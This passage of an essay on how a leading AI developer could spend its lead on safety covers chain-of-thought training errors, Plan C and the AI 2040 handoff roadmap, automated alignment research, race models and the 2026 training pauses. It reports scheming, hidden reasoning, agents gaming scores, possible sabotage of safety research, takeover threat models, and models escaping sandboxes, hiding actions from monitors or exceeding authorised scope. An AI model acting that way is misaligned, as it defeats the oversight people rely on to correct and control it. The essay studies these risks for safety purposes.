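By the four conditions, the practice of not training on a model's reasoning should spread poorly. Training on the reasoning can make a model look better for a while, buyers can't easily tell whether a developer has done so, and the main AI laws don't mention it. Following the rule takes few resources, but somebody has to make sure that no part of a very complicated training process breaks it.

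OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought, but in 2026 it discovered through a new detection system that automated graders had mistakenly seen the reasoning during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, though it could not rule out effects that are hard to measure. It let Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, check the analysis. Redwood mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

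Anthropic made the same kind of mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the system that assigned rewards could see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, most of them near the end of training. With Opus 4, Anthropic apparently hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid exposing the chain of thought this way.

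Redwood thinks that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all sound is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have a 99% chance of missing an error that affected 0.01% of episodes. Redwood estimates that setting up a fairly reliable process to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe, so the company had less reason to be careful here than elsewhere.

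In autumn 2025, neither Google DeepMind nor xAI said whether it trained on the chain of thought. DeepSeek's report on R1, published before OpenAI advised against the practice, says that DeepSeek graded the model's reasoning as well as its final answers when training it to be harmless. In 2026, two leading companies try to avoid training on the chain of thought but sometimes fail, and there is little evidence that developers of open-weight models have started avoiding it.

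Distillation could spread the fault to followers' models. Redwood warns that if a developer begins training a later model on an affected model's reasoning, the later model may partly inherit the habit of concealment. The warning is about a developer's own later models, but competitors may also train on a model's reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. A model trained on such text learns to produce explanations composed afterwards, which may have little to do with how it reaches an answer.

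OpenAI has tried to make the practice easier to adopt. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data and some of the code that OpenAI uses to measure how well a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Other developers can now check their own models without designing the tests first. This is an example of the fourth condition, a default that comes with a shared tool, but the release came only in April 2026, so it is too early to say who will use it.

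### Which defaults should outlast the lead

An inventor can expect followers to keep the safety defaults their customers would miss. Preference training is the clearest example, and followers seem increasingly likely to keep resistance to hijacking too, as more companies let AI agents read their mail and run their software. A written framework should also last where the law requires one, though its strictest promises may not. Refusals will probably survive in services sold to large companies, but people who don't want them will remove them from downloadable models, and will remove a filter that runs beside the model even sooner.

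The value of a surviving default also depends on how many followers have to keep it. If nine out of ten developers leave the chain of thought alone, people can still monitor those developers' models, and most of the benefit remains. Refusing to help with a biological weapon is different, because an attacker can choose the most permissive model. If five followers reach the capability and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping the refusal, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one drops it.

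An inventor with one to three usable months should therefore treat these two kinds of safeguard differently. If a safeguard helps even when only some followers adopt it, it is worth spending part of the lead on documentation, free code and ready-made tests, which reduce the work of adopting it. If a single model without the safeguard is enough to cause the harm, the inventor should assume that the protection will end when the lead does, and use the time to prepare defenders for such models.

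## Spending the lead on alignment research

Filters, refusals and early access for defenders mostly guard against misuse by people and protect much less against a misaligned system. Once AI systems do most of a laboratory's research, a hidden fault in their aims could pass into every later system they help to build. A leader that takes this danger seriously can pause work on making its AI more capable and use its staff, computers and the AI itself for alignment research.

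### Plans A to E

The time available for alignment research depends on who else is willing to slow down. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes five situations, ranging from worldwide cooperation to almost nobody trying to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
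| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead and use it for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the lead on misalignment, then hand off to AI quickly |
| D | A small team inside the leading company | Whatever the company's schedule leaves | Use a limited share of the computing power to reduce the risk |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to persuade others to act |

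Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgments, and time explains only part of the difference between them. A world that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably be more careful in other ways too.

Plan C covers an inventor with a lead of a few months. It assumes the company is willing to give up most of that lead, which many companies may not be. *Ten people on the inside* describes something closer to Plan D, in which ten employees worry about catastrophic misalignment while their company only claims to. Such a team cannot decide to spend the lead, so it must choose research that fits the company's timetable. Greenblatt weighed the likelihood of each situation against its risk and concluded that people working on the problem should mainly try to improve Plans C and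 D.

### The AI 2040 roadmap

A much more detailed version of Plan C appeared in July 2026 as a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project. The scenario itself is closer to Plan A. The group proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments don't act.

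The supplement, an alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, covers the case where no such agreement exists and a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead. They call it a very rough draft. It describes what they think such a company should do, but they expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

The company can begin by building the tests and tools it will need later. Today's AI systems are too weak to pose a major risk of takeover, but also too weak to transform safety research. This preparation phase ends when AI speeds up the company's research labour about threefold, or can do nearly everything that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025.

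After that, the company uses AI labour for safety research while it keeps developing stronger systems. By now the systems may be capable of scheming, or deliberately behaving well in tests while pursuing other aims. The company also uses some AI labour to gain time. For example, AI could help governments find ways to verify an international agreement, or help the company demonstrate dangers to officials who might then restrain less careful developers.

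The company pauses when its systems have the general ability to take over both AI development and safety research, even if the company cannot yet trust them to do so. Greenblatt and Larsen call this level Min-H, short for "minimum handoff". During the pause, the company stops raising general ability and works on making these particular systems trustworthy and good at safety research. The pause takes up most of the lead.

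The company then hands over to the AI systems, letting them design and align their successors, deal with outside threats and make strategic decisions. It still needs some of its lead at this point, because the AI systems must keep each new generation aligned, which may slow them down compared with a competitor that doesn't. If they find a way to do this with little extra effort, they can share the method, and competitors will have little reason to refuse it. If alignment still takes a lot of extra effort, they have to stay ahead of competitors or stop them, through regulation or, in the most drastic case, sabotage.

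Most of the research in the pause consists of building tests and improving the AI until it passes them for the right reasons. Schemers make this difficult because they try to pass every test. Researchers can study real schemers if they catch any, or train a model to act like one. They can also study harmless behaviour with a similar structure. In one experiment, a model expressed conservative political views only when it was confident that the user was conservative. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with low confidence, that half the value of such studies would come from real schemers, a third from harmless parallels and a sixth from trained imitations.

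The company also has to find out whether its AI can do research that people find hard to judge. It could give a model only the knowledge available in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible in hindsight. Or it could check whether the model rediscovers unpublished work by organisations such as MIRI. Training an AI to do better on these tests would probably make it more capable in general, so the company could worsen the danger it is trying to reduce.

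### Why the pause comes late

Greenblatt and Larsen save most of the lead for Min-H because stronger AI does more safety research per month. Researchers can also study the systems they are about to rely on, instead of weaker ones that may behave differently. But the company has to control increasingly capable systems until it pauses. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk in the earlier stages to have more time before the handoff.

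They would slow down earlier if the company could not control systems all the way to Min-H, or if it had an unusually large lead, which would leave time for both an early pause and a late one.

Poor security is another reason to slow down early. Suppose the other American companies have agreed to slow down and Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods. If the Americans slow down, the Chinese developers have less to steal and slow down too. Theft removes most of the American lead in this case, but it also means that waiting uses up almost none of what remains.

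Greenblatt and Larsen would go past Min-H before handing off if the AI's ability were limiting the research, but they think human understanding is more likely to be the limit, because even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for people to check its work. The company could also continue if it had a method that reliably prevented scheming in stronger systems. A safety team under Plan D may go past Min-H because it has no power to stop the company.

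It will also be hard to tell when a system has reached Min-H. Larsen is 80% confident that AI will be speeding up AI development by five to 100 times at that level, so a company cannot use a particular speed-up as the signal to pause. Greenblatt and Larsen expect most companies to pass the level without deliberately choosing to. People would gradually become too slow to follow what the AI systems were doing, and the systems would take over by default.

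Greenblatt and Larsen admit that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome even if a company follows the roadmap. The company would sometimes go ahead despite a substantial risk, because it expects a less careful competitor to do worse, and it might not learn how large the risk was. Following the roadmap could still be right for a company whose alternatives are worse, but it wouldn't make the handoff safe.

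### What 100 researchers could do in five months

Suppose a company has a lead of six months and keeps one month for the period after the handoff. Its 100 alignment researchers can work for the other five, which gives 500 researcher-months. Now suppose that AI does 80% of their work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. Then

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

and the company gets about 1,800 researcher-months of work, as much as the same people would do in a year and a half without AI.

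The work that AI doesn't speed up now takes most of the time. If AI cuts eight days of a ten-day project to 0.8 of a day, the project takes 2.8 days, and the other two days of work make up more than 70% of that time. The table shows how the total changes with different assumptions.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI's speed on that share | Overall speed-up | Researcher-months of work done in five months |
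|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 times | 2.2 | 1,100 |
| 80% | 2 times | 1.7 | 800 |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 | 1,800 |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 | 2,400 |
| 80% | Instant | 5 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 | 2,600 |

If the AI did its share instantly, the work would still go only five times faster. The company would gain slightly more by getting the original AI to help with half of the remaining fifth. It should therefore use its preparation time to work out which tasks still need people and why.

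The table also supports the late pause. If the company paused when its AI was only twice as fast on 80% of the work, it would get about 800 researcher-months from the same five months, less than half of what it would get by pausing later.

The remaining fifth would probably include deciding what to test and judging whether a result means what it seems to mean. If people have to check everything the AI produces, and checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work themselves, checking alone limits the speed-up to a factor of four. Researchers also have to wait for training runs, and writing the code faster doesn't shorten them.

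Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI to speed up safety research less than the rest of AI development, because researchers understand the problems less well and find the answers harder to check. Current AI is also better at coding than at safety research. On the other hand, safety research depends more on labour and less on computing power, so extra labour should help more there. They estimate that AI speeds up safety research about threefold on average while its effect on general AI research labour rises from threefold to fifteenfold. In one version, they raise the general speed-up to the power of 0.6, which gives a safety speed-up of 1.9 at the start and 5.1 at the end. The 3.6 in the example lies within this range.

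These figures hold only if the lead stays the same length while AI improves. But competitors can use AI too, and they may be working on capabilities, where AI helps more. If the company estimated its six-month lead from how fast competitors worked in the past, and AI now triples their speed, they could catch up in two months. A company that plans a pause based on the lags measured in 2026 could therefore run out of time long before it finishes.

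### Evidence from automated researchers

The best evidence on how much AI can speed up alignment research comes from Anthropic. In spring 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scored 0% if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 100% if the strong model reached its full ability.

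Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers reached 23% in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five more days. Each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and the copies shared their findings on a forum. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour.

But The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. Some agents had also found ways to game the score. A company that relied on such a result during a pause might hand off to a system that was no better aligned than before. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in this kind of research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Evaluation design would then make up much of the remaining fifth in the labour calculation.

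A second study, published in August, tested whether the agents' solutions also work elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. These included deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on a model and used the scores to improve their next attempt. They had to raise several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

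The agents succeeded with all ten faults. Anthropic reports that on deception, they closed 85% of the gap in safety, while human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not used and in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained.

This is better evidence than the spring result because it includes several checks on material the agents had not optimised for. But a factor of 4.7 is small compared with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A leader would need fixes that still worked on systems far more capable than the ones its researchers had tested.

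Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not improve the results. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need such guidance. If that is true of alignment research in general, AI can speed up choosing a direction too. In this study, however, people had already chosen the faults, and good ways of measuring them existed. Anthropic issued the paper under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the title limited to "well-characterized" failures fits the evidence better.

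*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that had similar success on the same kind of task, reducing sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with very little human help. Together these studies make it plausible that AI can do a large part of alignment work many times faster than people. They don't establish a speed-up for the whole field, since we can't tell how many months of human work the agents saved by closing 85% of a gap on a benchmark. They also don't cover scheming, the fault that matters most before a handoff, because a schemer would try to score well on any benchmark it recognised.

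A company also has to trust the AI that does the research. Greenblatt and Larsen list sabotage of safety research among the worst things a misaligned AI could do before the handoff, since people might not notice it. Running many agents together may make the problem worse. Other researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The 1,800 researcher-months in the example could therefore include work that makes the next system look safer without making it safer.

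### Why Soares and Yudkowsky want more than a year

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI expect a careful developer to run into problems that force it to redesign and retrain large parts of its system. Soares wrote the 2017 list described earlier, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, to illustrate how many such problems there could be.

In one of them, the developers discover that the system's aims differ from their own. They can change its aims only by rewarding it on huge amounts of data, but no such data exists for the task they want it to do. In another, they try to stop the system from thinking about geopolitics, and it stops working altogether. One part of the system had been managing a vital internal resource by having another part think about hypothetical geopolitical questions. Or the developers may decide that their original plan for using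 the system is unsafe and have to rebuild it for a different one.

Soares argues that developers who find such a fault still have to fix its cause. Under time pressure, they may remove only the symptom, which stops the alarms but leaves the system dangerous. Fixing the cause takes longer, partly because changing one part of a large working system can break others. For example, a programmer can add a feature to a simple copy of Twitter in an afternoon, but adding it to Twitter itself is far harder.

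AI labour would shorten these repairs, though probably not enough. Suppose each setback takes two months of redesign and two months of retraining. Without AI, the company could deal with one setback in a five-month pause. If AI made the redesign ten times as fast but didn't shorten the training run, each setback would take 2.2 months. The company could deal with two, leaving about 18 days for everything else, but a third would take it past its deadline.

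Some of the list is out of date. Soares imagined systems that could barely understand what people wanted or ask sensible questions about it, and language models are quite good at both. But he has not become more optimistic, and he now expects the trouble to start earlier. He thinks developers might glimpse an AI's thoughts, see that it is trying to kill everyone, and have no idea how to change it. If they trained the AI until the glimpses looked harmless, he expects it would learn to have those thoughts where they could not see them. OpenAI found a mild form of this when it penalized models for bad thoughts in their written reasoning.

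Soares and Yudkowsky therefore want the most careful developer to have a lead of more than a year, counting ideas it hasn't shared, and enough security to protect that lead. They also think it should have spent the preceding years working towards designs that are easier to align, because they expect attempts to align systems as opaque as today's to fail. On this view, a company that is four to seven months ahead with an ordinary language model lacks both the time and the right kind of system.

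The disagreement with Greenblatt and Larsen depends largely on whether developers can repair serious faults by training the existing model further, which takes weeks, or need to build a new one. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that further training can work, since it reduced all ten faults they studied. But those faults were visible in the model's behavior, and Soares mostly worries about faults that developers cannot measure or don't understand.

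### The case for trial and error

The roadmap relies heavily on trial and error. Researchers test a system, try a remedy, test it again on cases they held back, and repeat. Greenblatt and Larsen think this will probably work once AI is powerful enough to help. Some people are more optimistic and see a good chance of avoiding a takeover even if safety efforts hardly grow.

One reason for optimism is that the leader only needs AI that is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in these respects. It doesn't have to solve alignment for every future system. Greenblatt calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". An AI in the basin would still have faults, but each generation would have fewer than the last.

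Small differences at the start could have large effects later. Suppose each generation of AI removes a fifth of the faults it inherits and adds none. After ten generations, about 11% of the original faults remain. If each generation instead increases the number of faults by a fifth, there are about six times as many after ten generations. A company at the point of handoff would have to tell these two cases apart with little experience of either, and with a system that might deliberately mislead it.

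People who doubt that ordinary research is enough ask why anyone should wait for a pause to do it. If the methods are already known, donors and companies could pay every capable researcher to start today. Greenblatt and Larsen can reply that the most useful experiments need systems that don't exist yet, and that AI will later make the same labour much cheaper. But this reply doesn't cover the tests and tools that researchers can build now.

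Trial and error also depends on noticing the errors. Greenblatt and Larsen consider three ways it could fail. The company might realise that its tests don't work, or find that each round takes too long. In either case it could turn to methods it has good reason to trust in advance, such as keeping an AI's reasoning readable so that the AI cannot scheme unnoticed. In the third case, the tests don't work but the company believes they do. It then has no reason to change its plan, and extra researcher-months may only make it more confident.

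### Letting a rival overtake and sharing the research

A leader that runs out of time can also let a rival overtake it. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer has discussed this option, in which the company exports its safety research to whoever moves ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen call it "self immolation". The company could move all its resources from capabilities to safety and preparation for a handoff. Giving up the lead would also show governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously.

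In the earlier example, the company had five months before it had to hand off. Suppose it stops for good instead. Its rival needs six months to catch up and another four to reach its own handoff. That gives the company ten months for alignment research, or about 3,600 researcher-months at the same speed-up. If the value of the research is proportional to the amount, exporting it is better only if the rival is more than 50% likely to use it.

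That chance may well be lower. A rival that has just taken the lead would have to delay its own plans to adopt another company's methods, which may not suit its system. It would also make the final judgment about when to hand off, and it may be less careful than the company that stepped aside. Greenblatt and Larsen take this objection seriously but warn that it is convenient for any company that wants to stay in front. They expect chief executives to strongly resist stepping aside, though they find it plausible that people will later see it as the obviously moral choice.

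Another way to avoid a handoff to AI would be to copy human brains into computers, so that people could think at the speed of AI. Greenblatt and Larsen guess that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, and consider it almost hopeless under Plan C.

A company can also share its alignment research without giving up its lead. If it publishes its methods during the pause, competitors can use them whether or not the company finishes its own work in time. Free tools and a clear account of which remedies failed would save a hurried rival more time than a paper about the remedy that worked.

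## Whether a leader will spend its lead while rivals approach

Plan C assumes that the leading company will stop improving its AI while its rivals carry on. Game theory can show when this would be sensible, at least under simple assumptions. Companies have faced smaller versions of this choice since 2022, which provides some evidence of what they do in practice.

### How much safety a lead pays for

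*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill and resources, and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

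A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With no enmity (*e* = 0), a team doesn't mind who wins. At the maximum (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses precautions *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own to just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

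*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants its own AI to succeed, so it takes as many precautions as it can without losing the race. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

Suppose complete precautions would take ten months. A lead of one month is then a Δ of 0.1.

| Lead | Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) | Maximum enmity (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months of precautions, 80% chance of disaster | 1 month of precautions, 90% chance of disaster |
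| 4 months | 8 months, 20% | 4 months, 60% |
| 10 months | 10 months, 0% | 10 months, 0% |

With moderate enmity, a leader that is four months ahead can spend eight months on safety, because its rival also fears a disaster. The rival could overtake it by spending less than four months on safety, but would then have at most a 40% chance of success. If the rival stays behind, the leader has an 80% chance of success, which the rival values half as much as its own, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking.

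A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary would overtake the leader as soon as it could, and the leader would again have only four months. So a leader that wants more time has a reason to publish its evidence of danger, even if it keeps its method secret.

The model is crude because it has one race with one winner, whereas real companies release several AI systems a year and can recover from second place. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a 2022 model goes further by combining the security fears of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race.

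Experiments with people support the idea that competitive pressure makes developers take more risks with safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the faster, unsafe option. Players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, so one player's risk-taking could spread to the other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which races led technology companies to ignore or minimise safety work. Players in a game risk very little, so these results are better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of its strength.

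### When knowing more about rivals raises the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also asked how the danger depends on what the teams know. They modeled each team's capability as a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides who wins the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

If none of the *n* teams knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*). A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, as before. When μ is small enough that nobody reaches complete safety, the average chances of disaster are:

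- Nobody knows any capabilities: 1 − μ/(*en*)
- Each team knows its own: 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))
- Everyone knows everyone's: 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1))

For larger μ the last two formulas become longer, but the idea is the same. The table gives the results for two teams.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, μ = 1 | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
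| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's position, including its own. A team in that situation gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting a precaution, and it accepts more danger if it does win. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut much more. A leader that sees it is far ahead takes full care, but on average this doesn't offset the added danger from close races. Knowing more generally adds danger, but the last column shows an exception. When there is less enmity and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the positions than for each to know only its own.

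AI companies today are fairly close to the full-information case, because benchmarks show roughly where each of them stands. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much to change this, and they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They put more hope in reducing enmity, for example through joint projects, and in having fewer teams. With *e* = 1, μ = 1 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

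### When cheaper safety means more speed

In the race above, a given level of safety always slows a developer by the same amount. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues later modelled what happens when research reduces that slowdown. A developer can then keep its speed and lower its risk, or it can go faster instead.

Suppose a developer runs a 10% risk of disaster, the risk rises in proportion to the developer's speed, and a new safety tool halves the risk at any given speed. If the developer keeps its pace, the risk falls to 5%. If it goes 50% faster, the risk is 7.5%, and half the benefit is gone. It would have to more than double its speed for the risk to exceed the original 10%.

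I think the advice in earlier sections to make safeguards cheap and share them with followers still holds, because a rival that is already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response. But the advice is weaker for a rival held back mainly by fear of an accident, because a free safeguard removes its main reason to go slowly.

### Claude and GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023

Anthropic trained the first version of its assistant Claude in the spring of 2022. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it chose to use the model for safety research before releasing it, and that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it reached 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023.

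It is unclear how much of a lead Anthropic gave up. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so even if Claude was ahead of every other model in the spring, its lead lasted only a few months. Anthropic did give up the chance to launch the first popular AI assistant, and it postponed the race it feared by well under a year.

The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had wanted to release ChatGPT quickly because they feared that rivals would release their own chatbots first. If so, Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot did not reassure OpenAI, which had no way of knowing how long a rival would wait.

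OpenAI spent seven months on GPT-4 between the end of training and its launch on 14 March 2023. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get harmful behaviour out of the model, and OpenAI used what they found in further training and in its filters. OpenAI reported these results:

| Measure | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Answering requests for forbidden content | 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 |
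| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on a standard test | 0.73% of answers, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |

These figures compare GPT-4 with an older and weaker model, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the seven months. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, before the seven months were over, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users.

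OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would both slow the race, but OpenAI still launched in March.

Still, seven months is a long time by the standards of 2026. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for almost a year after its release, so OpenAI's lead, counted from August 2022, was about 19 months. OpenAI used more than a third of that lead before launching the model. This fits the race model, in which a leader takes more care when it is far ahead, although OpenAI could not have known in 2022 how large its lead would be.

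### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the most generous promise of any leading developer. It said it would stop competing with a project that shares its values and cares about safety, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In the race model, this amounts to setting the enmity to zero, so the leader could take complete precautions however small its lead.

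OpenAI itself decides whether another project deserves the help it has promised. It has not publicly invoked the promise, even though both OpenAI and Anthropic have talked about automating AI research within a few years. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it does not require OpenAI to slow down when it is ahead.

Anthropic's promise does concern the leader. Until February 2026 the company had committed itself to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors:

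| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
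| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has made no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the earlier sections suggest is most likely. It argues that a pause could then make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

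Anthropic's policy puts into writing the choice that the leader faces in the race model. In the model, safety falls gradually as the lead shrinks, but Anthropic's rule depends on whether the lead is "significant", which the policy does not define in months. The policy also requires "clear evidence" about competitors, which a company can rarely have because competitors' unreleased models are secret.

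The promise may soon matter. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR may have measured something slightly different, but the two numbers are close enough that Anthropic should be asking whether it has reached the threshold.

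GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one respectable reason for the change that has nothing to do with rivals. Under the old policy, a company that declared its model dangerous might have to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards, so it had an incentive not to say so. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its promises and had said so. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. The episode is still discouraging for anyone trying to predict what a leader will do, because Anthropic gave up the strict promise before it ever had to keep it.

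### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both leading American companies did stop some of their work.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face and the cyber abilities of Astra |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got limited internet access |
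| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment work, without an incident |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Misuse |

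The August pause was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it ran smaller ones to check its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had broken into four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

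OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate its experiments from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the internal activity of its strongest models whenever those models are being trained or tested with tools. If an alert points to a serious breach and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This safety tax lasts long after the pause and may set OpenAI back more than the pause itself did.

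The new controls did not prevent the September incident, in which a research model exploited a configuration error. OpenAI paused training again and had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

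Outsiders could check some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its live safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The eleven-day pause was long enough to find and fix several weaknesses but hardly long enough to change how the models behave, and OpenAI ended it because containment had improved.

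The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September, during this pause, that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. Shelving it may cost more than the pauses, since a company earns nothing from a model it does not release.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. The Straits Times reported that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to make future models more capable.

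### Six weeks, or two to three days

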